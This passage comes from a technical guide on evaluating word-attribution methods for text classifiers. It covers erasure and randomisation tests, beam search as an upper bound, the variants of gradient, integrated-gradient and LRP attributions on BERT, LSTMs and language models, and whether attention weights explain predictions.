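| Integrated gradients | 38 | 43 | 39 | 49 |
| KernelSHAP | 22 | 26 | 10 | 9 |
| Random | 61 | 49 | 58 | 42 |

KernelSHAP did as well on the untrained IMDB classifier as on the trained one. One of the 16 untrained classifiers gave every text the same answer. On the other 15, the four methods in the study beat random scores in 56 of 60 cases.

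An untrained classifier still computes its answer from the words, and a faithful method should find the words that affect that answer. Zafar and colleagues' result is therefore not a failure of the methods, though they count it as one. It does show that a good erasure score is not evidence that the classifier learned anything sensible.

A more revealing check is whether the explanations change when the classifier does. Zafar and colleagues measured the overlap between the top 25% of tokens in two attributions. Identical sets score 100, and two random rankings of a long text would score about 14. They compared each trained classifier with its untrained version and with a second one trained from a different random start. The two trained classifiers agreed on 88% to 98% of answers, so their explanations should overlap much more than those of a trained and an untrained classifier.

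| Method | Overlap with second trained classifier | Overlap with untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

KernelSHAP gave different explanations for the trained and untrained classifiers. The gradient norm and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input, gave nearly the same explanations whether or not the final layers were trained. Some overlap is unavoidable because the classifiers share most of their encoder, and training changed at most its last two layers. But KernelSHAP's low overlap suggests that different words did matter to the untrained classifiers, and that the gradient scores mostly failed to reflect this. Randomising the encoder as well would make the test harder.

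*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a general significance test. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. A researcher applies the explanation method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, then computes a p-value with the same formula as in ICE. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. The random networks can have entirely new weights, new weights in one block only, or only part of the usual training, and each choice tests something different.

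The paper uses probes, small classifiers trained to read information such as sentiment from a network's internal numbers. Probes on every layer of BERT did far better than guessing on IMDB sentences. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, because much of the information was already in the words and survived a pass through random layers.

The test can mislead when the explanations are attributions. The paper suggests scoring an attribution by how well it correlates with the measured effects of changing the input. If the change is deleting one word, leave-one-out has a correlation of 1 on any network, trained or random, so the p-value would be 1 even though the explanation is perfect by that measure. The overlap check is more useful for comparing methods.

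### How occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP score words

Occlusion is another name for leave-one-out when it removes one word at a time. It needs one run of the classifier per word, plus one for the full text. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that no method can beat it on two common tests. One correlates the scores with the effect of removing each word, which is how occlusion computes them. The other checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the answer. (With more than two classes this second result can fail, because the word that lowers the score most need not be the one that lets another class overtake it.)

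LIME removes many words at once:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, usually with more weight on copies close to the original.
4. Use each word's coefficient in that model as its score.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time to an empty text. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so KernelSHAP samples some of them and fits a linear model, weighting the samples so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

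A small example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose two classifiers each output 1 or 0 depending on three words. The first outputs 1 if any of the words is present, and the second only if all three are. The table shows each word's score if LIME and KernelSHAP use all eight possible copies and LIME weights them equally.

| Method | Any one word is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
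| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it can give low scores to two words that provide the same evidence. Shapley values and LIME also use copies of the text with most of the words removed, so their scores reflect that each word can matter. The Shapley values add up to the total change in the output, which is 1, but LIME's scores need not.

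How well LIME and KernelSHAP perform depends on their settings, especially the number of copies. Fifty copies are too few to reliably estimate 200 coefficients for a 200-word review, so a new method could beat LIME just because LIME was run on too few copies. Zafar and colleagues used 2,048 copies plus two for every token. Hase and colleagues allowed every method in their comparison about 1,000 passes through the classifier, which is fairer than leaving each at its default. A paper should report the number of copies and the operator that each method uses.

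### When a method and a test share an operator

An erasure test is similar to an explanation method. If a comprehensiveness test removes only one word, its result is that word's occlusion score. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) conclude that such tests measure how similar two methods are and provide little evidence about faithfulness.

To demonstrate the problem, they compared three methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2. Leave-one-out deletes the word being scored. Marg replaces it with words generated by a language model and averages the results. HEDGE scores a word or phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding tokens. The table shows the fall in probability under three versions of the test. A larger fall is better in the first two.

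| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words with a language model's proposals | Pad the unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Ju and colleagues treat higher scores as better in the last column too, so each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Leave-one-out and Marg swap order when only the operator changes, although Marg's lead of 0.013 is small and has no measure of uncertainty. The last column also changes which words the test removes, so HEDGE's win there can't be attributed to the operator alone.

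Other methods have this advantage too. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) gives a similar warning about LIME, and *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) discusses how someone could deliberately exploit the freedom in such tests.

Ju and colleagues recommend against using erasure tests to compare methods at all. That goes too far, because these tests show how a classifier responds when words are removed, and a method that predicts this response well has got something right. It is enough to check whether one method's lead over another holds under a second way of removing words.

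### Searching for the best score

Direct search looks for the words that produce a high comprehensiveness score, without relying on a theory of importance. Hase and colleagues tested several versions, each limited to about 1,000 passes per explanation. The simplest, random search, draws random word sets of the allowed size, scores each one and keeps the best. The strongest, parallel local search, runs ten searches from random starting sets. Each search repeatedly tries a neighbouring set and moves to it only if the score improves.

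They compared the methods in ten settings: five datasets, each with ordinary classifiers and with classifiers trained on masked texts. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine settings, but LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in seven. Parallel local search had the best sufficiency in all ten and the best comprehensiveness in nine, leading LIME by up to 20.8 points.

Besides using the test's scores, the search methods had the advantage of selecting a new set of words for each cut-off, and separate sets for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. LIME had to use one ranking for every cut-off and both measures.

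Zhou and Shah removed that advantage by using beam search to look for the single ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Edin and colleagues later used beam search to find the limits for normalised scores. Zhou and Shah's classifier was a RoBERTa model for SST-2, and the sentences had 19 words on average.

The table's second column scores each method's comprehensiveness on a scale from 0% (random ranking) to 100% (the search result). The third column gives the share of words that the test must remove before the answer changes, so lower is better. The last column comes from a separate test with planted sentences.

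| Ranking | Comp. | Position between the limits | Words removed before the answer changes | Planted words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 100% | 25.2% | 67% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 89% | 28.1% | 72% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 75% | 36.1% | 61% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 59% | 39.6% | 60% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 56% | 40.6% | 72% |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 21% | 54.5% | 70% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0% | 72.3% | 25% |

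The upper limit shows how much room is left for improvement. LIME already covers 89% of the distance to it, so a new method that scored 0.70 on this classifier would be only a small improvement over LIME, however large its lead over the gradient norm. The search also ran slightly faster than LIME, taking 4.37 seconds per explanation with a beam size of 100, against 4.75 for LIME. With a beam size of 1, it took 0.38 seconds and still reached 0.717.

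### Whether search is a fair rival

Zhou and Shah think researchers should use the search as an explanation method. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, they argue, there is no reason to prefer a method that scores lower on both. Anyone who rejects the search result must believe that the score leaves out something important, in which case a high score is also weaker evidence for their own method.

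Many established methods also optimise a score of this kind. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows this for a measure called infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes as the gap between the change that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

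Here φ is the list of attribution scores, I is a change to the input, and the average is over many such changes. If the fall predicted from the scores is 0.5 and the actual fall in the output is 0.3, that change contributes 0.04. Many methods minimise infidelity, each for its own type of change. A search that optimises comprehensiveness directly is therefore more like these methods than it seems.

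The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also supports this side. If being faithful means predicting the effects of certain changes, it is legitimate to optimise those predictions, as long as the model's training included such changes. Hase and colleagues likewise recommend search only for classifiers trained on masked texts.

The case against search is that it is guaranteed, or nearly guaranteed, to win on its own test, so its win is not evidence about the test. Zhou and Shah themselves show how easy it is to build a test with a fixed winner. A test that scores all explanations by how close they are to those of one chosen method, such as LIME, gives that method a perfect score.

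Search can also exploit a classifier's odd behavior on out-of-distribution inputs. On BoolQ, random search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.56 with ordinary classifiers but only 0.32 with those trained on masked texts. Hase and colleagues think that fragments that push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when fragments are unlike its training data. If so, some of the high scores would come from finding such fragments rather than evidence.

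Zhou and Shah tested whether their search had overfitted the metric. The search did well on two other erasure tests, and it kept its lead when they added random noise to the rankings. But those tests also delete words, so they are very similar to the metric the search had optimised.

The planted evidence is a more independent check, because the search has no access to the right answer. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels and inserted matching words or sentences, such as "A total waste of time." for a negative label. When they inserted a single word, the search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When they inserted whole sentences for both labels, the search found 67% of the planted words, LIME found 72%, and the gradient norm, which was far behind on comprehensiveness, found 70%. When only positive reviews received a planted sentence, the search came first with 92%, against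 84% for LIME. SHAP was best in two other experiments, which replaced common words such as "a" or "in" according to the label.

This is good evidence that the search doesn't just produce high-scoring nonsense. It also shows that the ranking with the best erasure score doesn't always best identify what the classifier learned. When both labels have planted sentences, removing a positive one takes away evidence for that label without adding any for the other. Zhou and Shah think this mismatch explains the weaker result.

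Search should therefore serve as an upper limit rather than a competitor on the test it optimises. A new method shouldn't be rejected for scoring below search, and one that scores close to it has little room left to improve on that test. Search can be compared fairly with other methods on tests it didn't optimise, such as planted evidence or erasure with a different operator. The same rule should apply to any new method whose training or settings were chosen to raise comprehensiveness.

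## Choosing and configuring gradient attributions

Word-removal methods may run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times for one explanation. Most gradient attributions need only one forward and one backward pass, so papers often include one for comparison. But "the gradient method" can refer to many versions. Bastings and colleagues tested more than a dozen on the same classifiers. On BERT, the best version found nearly every planted token, while others missed more than half.

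### The formulas

Let f be the classifier's output, xᵢ the embedding of token i, and gᵢ the gradient of f at that embedding. Both xᵢ and gᵢ are lists of d numbers, and d is 768 in the standard BERT. The methods differ in how they turn these numbers into one score sᵢ:

- Gradient norm: sᵢ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … + gᵢd²). This is the L2 norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values instead.
- Gradient mean: sᵢ = (gᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂ + … + gᵢd) / d.
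- Gradient×Input: sᵢ = gᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + … + gᵢdxᵢd, the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.
- Integrated gradients: sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of gᵢ at the m points b + (k/m)(x − b), for k = 1 to m), where b is the reference input and m is the number of steps.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions. Token A has the gradient (0.6, −0.8) and the embedding (1, 0.5), and token B has the gradient (0.1, 0.1) and the embedding (2, 1). The gradient norm ranks A far ahead of B, with scores of 1.0 and 0.14. The gradient mean ranks B ahead of A, with scores of 0.1 and −0.1, and so does Gradient×Input, with scores of 0.3 and 0.2.

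Integrated gradients is meant to solve a problem called saturation. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) repeats a standard example, in which a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so Gradient×Input gives x no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients takes the average gradient between x = 0 and x = 2, which is 0.5, and multiplies it by the change in x, which is 2. The resulting score of 1 equals the whole change in the output.

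The scores from integrated gradients should add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's outputs for the real input x and the reference input b. If the sum is far from that difference, there are too few steps to capture the full change in output.

### Logits and probabilities

For a classifier with two categories, p = sigmoid(z), and the chain rule gives:

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × gradient of z

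The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word in a text, so it changes the size of the gradient norm and Gradient×Input scores but not the order of the words. With integrated gradients, it can also change the order, because p varies along the path from the reference input. If integrated gradients explains the probability, the steps where p is near 0 or 1 add little to the scores.

Bastings and colleagues found, as this predicts, that switching between logits and probabilities made a clear difference only to integrated gradients. When the method started from mask tokens, the switch lowered its precision for a single planted token in BERT from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST2, and from 0.69 to 0.27 on Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments. With more than two categories, the choice can matter for the other methods too, because the gradient of a probability also depends on the other categories' logits.

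### Scores on planted shortcuts

The table gives precision for BERT on the three types of planted shortcut: the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair. Integrated gradients explains the logit here, and LIME uses 3,000 copies of the text with an unknown-word token in place of the removed words. A random ranking scored 0.10 or less.

| Method for BERT | SST2: single | SST2: context | SST2: pair | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: pair | Toxicity: single | Toxicity: context | Toxicity: pair |
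|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients from mask tokens | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
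| Integrated gradients from padding | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The gradient norm scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine tests, and the choice between L1 and L2 made no difference. The mean of the same gradients stayed near 0.4.

The reference input had almost as large an effect. For the single token on IMDB, integrated gradients scored 0.28 with padding as the reference, 0.59 with zeros and 0.99 with mask tokens. The argument for using zeros with images does not carry over to BERT, where no word has an embedding of zeros. Cui and Fan argue that zeros are the natural choice for images because an all-zero image is black and has no content. Mask tokens did at least as well as zeros on all nine tests, but did not always beat padding. Bastings and colleagues kept the special tokens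 that mark the start and end of the text when they used mask tokens as the reference input.

The number of steps mattered much less. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed most scores by 0.03 or less. The exceptions came from explaining the probability with mask tokens as the reference. For example, the score for the token in context on IMDB rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

LIME came second to the gradient norm on most of the tests, but only with enough perturbed copies of the text. On IMDB, its score for the ordered pair rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, and using 3,000 added only 0.01. Replacing words with the mask token instead of the unknown-word token lowered its score for the token in context on SST2 from 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues think BERT handles the unknown-word token better because that token, unlike the mask token, appears during fine-tuning.

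The LSTM results look very different:

| Method for the LSTM | SST2: single | SST2: context | SST2: pair | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: pair | Toxicity: single | Toxicity: context | Toxicity: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
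| Gradient×Input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients from unknown-word tokens | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

When a shortcut consisted of two tokens, the gradient norm usually found one token and missed the other. Gradient×Input beat the gradient norm on seven of the nine tests, and a reference input of zeros worked well. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient is less noisy in BERT because its residual connections carry each token's numbers past a layer and add them to that layer's output, but they did not test this. Either way, researchers comparing methods cannot take their configuration from a study of another type of network.

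### A study in which gradient methods came first

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared gradient methods with LIME, occlusion and sampled Shapley values. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets, using five random starts for each network. They measured faithfulness, agreement with human highlights, how well the explanations indicate the classifier's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. When the scores were averaged across these properties, a gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of network and dataset.

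That average mixes faithfulness with plausibility, so the faithfulness scores are more useful here. The test masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, starting with the top-ranked ones, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. Lower is better. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, averaged | 38.0 | 49.3 | 39.2 |
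| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The name "InputXGradient" covers two methods, so its place among the best methods here does not contradict the results of Bastings and colleagues. Both versions multiply each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding. The averaged version then adds up the products and divides by d, so it ranks words exactly as Gradient×Input does, and it did about as badly as a random ranking. The version that did well takes the length of the vector of products, which is never negative. Zaman and Belinkov found a similar gap between averaging and taking the length in their translation test.

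Averaging did not hurt the plain gradient, probably because Atanasova and colleagues took absolute values first. Their average would then be the L1 norm divided by d, which ranks words the same way as the L1 norm. Bastings and colleagues note that Pezeshkpour and colleagues cite the Atanasova study for the gradient mean, which keeps the signs and is a much weaker method.

The word-removal methods may also have done poorly because of their settings. Occlusion replaced words with zeros, while the test used mask tokens. For BERT on e-SNLI, LIME took less than half as much computation as occlusion, so it can't have used many copies of each text. Its score there also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.8 across the five training runs. On film reviews, no method clearly beat the random ranking for BERT. The study is good evidence that the norm works better than the signed average, but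 weaker evidence that gradient methods work better than LIME.

### Why the mean and the dot product fail in BERT

Atanasova and colleagues think the average does badly because it smooths out the differences between hundreds of values. A more exact reason is that positive and negative values cancel. A gradient of (3, −3, 1, −1) has a norm of 4.5 but a mean of 0, even though small changes to that token could change the output a great deal.

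In BERT the cancellation is complete, because of a step called layer normalisation. BERT adds a word vector, a position vector and a vector for the text segment to get one vector x for each token. It then subtracts the mean m of the numbers in x and divides by their standard deviation:

yⱼ = (xⱼ − m) / √(V + ε)

V is the variance of the numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The network then rescales y with learned weights, which does not affect the argument.)

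Adding the same amount to every number in x does not change the output, because the step subtracts the mean. The output's slope in that direction is therefore zero. This slope is the sum of the numbers in the gradient, so the gradient's mean is zero for every token, whatever the classifier has learned. Any nonzero score computed from this mean is a rounding error.

Multiplying x by a constant changes almost nothing either, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. To see what this does to Gradient×Input, replace x with cx:

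yⱼ(c) = c(xⱼ − m) / √(c²V + ε)

The slope of this expression with respect to c, at c = 1, is yⱼ × ε / (V + ε). By the chain rule, the slope of the whole output f with respect to c is the dot product of x and its gradient. Hence:

x · (gradient at x) = ε / (V + ε) × [y · (gradient at y)]

Since ε is tiny compared with V, the left side is close to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derive the same relation in *XAI for Transformers*, writing the factor as 1 − V / (V + ε). They describe the mean and variance as taken over the tokens of a text, whereas BERT normalises each token's vector separately. The algebra is the same, but in BERT the cancellation affects every token's score as well as the total.

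For example, let x = (2, 0, −2), and let the output be the first component of x after normalisation, which is 1.22. The gradient at x is (0.10, −0.20, 0.10). Its norm is 0.25, so the output depends on x. The gradient's mean is 0, and its dot product with x is 0.20 + 0 − 0.20 = 0.

Some programs compute Gradient×Input from the word vector alone, without the position and segment vectors. The three dot products must still add up to about zero, so the word's score is roughly the negative of the combined position and segment scores, which is unlikely to be what a user wants to know.

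Integrated gradients from zeros matched Gradient×Input to two decimals on all nine tests for the same reason. If the path shrinks every token's full vector towards zero, normalisation undoes the shrinking and the output stays constant until just before the end. The gradient grows along the path but keeps its direction. Averaging over 100 steps multiplies every score by about 5.2, and averaging over 1,000 steps multiplies it by about 7.5, so the ranking of the words stays the same. The entire change in the output happens between the last step and zero, where the method computes no gradients. Adding up the scores would reveal the failure, because the total would be near zero even if f(x) − f(b) is large.

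The ranks in the BERT experiment fit this explanation. Gradient×Input ranked the single token in SST2 first in 29% of texts, but the token's mean rank was 17. Its average rank in the other texts must have been about 23 or 24, near the bottom for sentences of about 20 words. The method seems to have given the planted token a large score with an unpredictable sign. Rounding errors would produce this pattern, since they tend to be largest where the gradient is largest. The gradient mean also scored far above chance on precision, but its mean ranks were no better than a random ranking's.

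Reversing all of such a method's rankings can't fix it, because the sign is wrong in some texts and right in others. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of the score might help, but the gradient norm also measures magnitude and doesn't depend on what remains after positive and negative terms cancel.

### Repairing Gradient×Input

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the cancellation. It passes the model's output back through the network one layer at a time. Each layer divides the amount it receives, called relevance, among its inputs, and the total should stay the same. In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. If contributions of 3 and −1 produce an output of 2 with a relevance of 1, the inputs get 1.5 and −0.5.

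Ali and colleagues adapted LRP to transformers such as BERT. Besides layer normalisation, they found a problem in attention, where each token's new vector is a weighted average of other vectors. The weights themselves depend on the tokens, so Gradient×Input partly counts the same input twice, and the total changes from one layer to the next. Their remedy takes only a few changes to the code:

1. In every attention layer, treat the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient.
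2. In every layer normalisation, treat the denominator √(V + ε) as a constant.
3. Compute Gradient×Input as usual.

These changes affect only the gradient, not the classifier's predictions. In the example above, the gradient at x = (2, 0, −2) becomes (0.41, −0.20, −0.20), and its dot product with x equals the output, 1.22.

To test the method, Ali and colleagues started with a text of unknown-word tokens and put the real words back in order of importance. Each score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher scores are better.

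| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| With constant denominators | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from layer normalisation. The two changes together also scored best on the study's seven other datasets, which include tweets, dialogue, images and molecules, and beat several attention methods, including attention rollout. The repair improves Gradient×Input, but the comparison left out the gradient norm and integrated gradients, so we can't tell from these results whether the repaired method is better than the simplest gradient attribution.

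Plain Gradient×Input did much better in the experiments by Ali and colleagues than in those by Bastings and colleagues, possibly because of the vectors used. The exact cancellation applies to vectors that feed straight into layer normalisation, but Ali and colleagues used the vectors "present in the first layer", which may already have passed through it. Researchers who include Gradient×Input in a comparison should report which vectors they used.

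*AttnLRP* (2024) doesn't treat the attention weights as constants, so it can credit a word for directing attention to another word, which Ali and colleagues' version can't. When the network multiplies an attention weight by a token's vector, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each, then propagates the weight's half back to the tokens that determined it. The paper reports better faithfulness than earlier methods on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, with about as much computation as a single backward pass.

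Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that AttnLRP is also a modified Gradient×Input. To split the relevance of a product in half, they write the product as the sum of two halves and treat one half as a constant when computing the gradient. The product's value stays the same, but only half of the gradient flows back to each factor. Their code ran almost twice as fast as the original on BERT and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B, so running time is no longer a good reason to leave AttnLRP out.

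### Results on language models

Arras and colleagues tested these methods on subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the subject "keys" requires "are", not "is". They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms in about 29,000 natural sentences, using only those that the model got right. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens. ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit into contributions by following vectors through the attention layers, does not work on BERT without a substantial redesign.

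| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
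| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

The gradient norm tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base but was close to chance on both Llama models. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit was clearly best. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the model families differ so much. They left out integrated gradients because, they argue, a user without known answers can't choose its reference input and number of steps. That is a fair point about practical use, but the table therefore can't show whether AttnLRP beats well-configured integrated gradients.

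The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb form did so because of the subject, but the model could also rely on another noun that happens to be plural. The labels can be wrong too. An earlier test of this kind always labeled the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to another verb. On GPT2-small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with corrected ones, on a measure of how highly a method ranks the subject.

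*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also found an advantage for LRP, using 60 cases in which a language model made a mistake. The researchers changed the highest-ranked tokens until the mistake disappeared. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with an older form of LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient. Both forms of LRP led to a fix in every case, compared with 96.7% for the gradient. With only 60 cases, the gap between the two forms of LRP is too small to matter, and the paper concludes that either would work.

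Liu and colleagues took a different approach with their Jacobian Scopes, which are gradient norms for different properties of the output. Let h be the last vector inside the model, from which it computes the logits of all possible next words. The method chooses a direction v and takes the gradient norm of v · h at each input token. There are three versions:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one target word, so it is the ordinary gradient norm of that logit.
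- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to h alters the whole set of probabilities most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of h itself. Moving along it makes the model more or less confident without changing the order of the words it considers.

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope do not require the target word. To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues set the vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured the change in the log probability of the correct next word, so a more negative change is better. The table shows some of their results for LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, and for German-to-English translation.

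| Method | Llama-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.71 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Gradient×Input | −1.28 | −1.72 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.68 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.86 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.77 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

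Scores that ignored the target word did as well as scores computed for it, which is surprising because the test measures the target word's probability. Liu and colleagues think the tokens that shift the whole set of probabilities are usually the ones the likely words depend on. Across six models and two datasets, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 cases, although many of the gaps are small. Integrated gradients won on translation with Gemma-3 4B, and another comparison was inconclusive. The Scopes also had some advantage because the best of the three was chosen after seeing the results.

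For a classifier with two categories, Fisher Scope ranks words exactly as the gradient norm of the difference between the two logits does, because only the direction of change in h that changes this difference can alter the two probabilities. With three or more categories, the two rankings can differ.

The results for Llama-3.2 1B are hard to reconcile with those of Arras and colleagues. The gradient norm was close to chance at finding the subject of a verb, but far better than chance in a token-removal test. The two tests use different tasks and define success differently. A ranking can also do well in a removal test by picking tokens that the model needs to work at all. Liu and colleagues found raised scores for the first tokens of a text, which they attribute to attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Setting such a token to zero could disrupt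 the model without showing that the token was evidence for the answer.

### The minimum set of gradient attributions

No gradient attribution was best on every network, so a comparison needs several. For each, the paper should state the output it explains, the vectors it uses and how it reduces them to one score. LIME belongs beside them, with at least 1,000 copies per text. A reasonable minimum is:

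- **The gradient norm of the logit, for every network.** It costs almost nothing and is the hardest to beat on BERT. Do not replace it with the signed mean.
- **Integrated gradients of the logit, with at least 100 steps.** For BERT, start from mask tokens and keep the special tokens in place. For an LSTM, try zeros and unknown-word tokens. Check that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b).
- **Gradient×Input, for an LSTM.** For BERT and other transformers, use AttnLRP or the version with constant attention weights and denominators. Plain Gradient×Input can appear as well, but beating it on BERT means little.
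- **AttnLRP, for a language model used as a classifier.** Add ALTI-Logit where it supports the model, especially for GPT-2.

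## Including attention-based attributions

Many text classifiers compute attention weights, one number per word, when making a prediction. These weights are an obvious choice to include in a comparison because they require no extra computation and readers expect them. But researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the weights explain the classifier's predictions, and part of that disagreement rests on a test that can't resolve it.

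### What an attention weight measures

The dispute began with classifiers that have a single attention layer. An LSTM reads the text and produces a vector hᵢ for each word. The attention layer gives each vector a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢ that add up to 1. The classifier averages the vectors using these weights and computes a logit z from the average, with a vector w and a constant b that it learned in training:

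z = w · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ) + b

Using attention as an attribution means ranking the words by their attention weights αᵢ. But position i adds αᵢ × (w · hᵢ) to the logit, so the attention weight is only one of two factors in a word's contribution. Suppose the text is "superb film", with an attention weight of 0.3 on "superb" and 0.7 on "film", and w · hᵢ is 3.0 for "superb" and 0.1 for "film". The contributions are 0.90 and 0.07, but attention ranks "film" first. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

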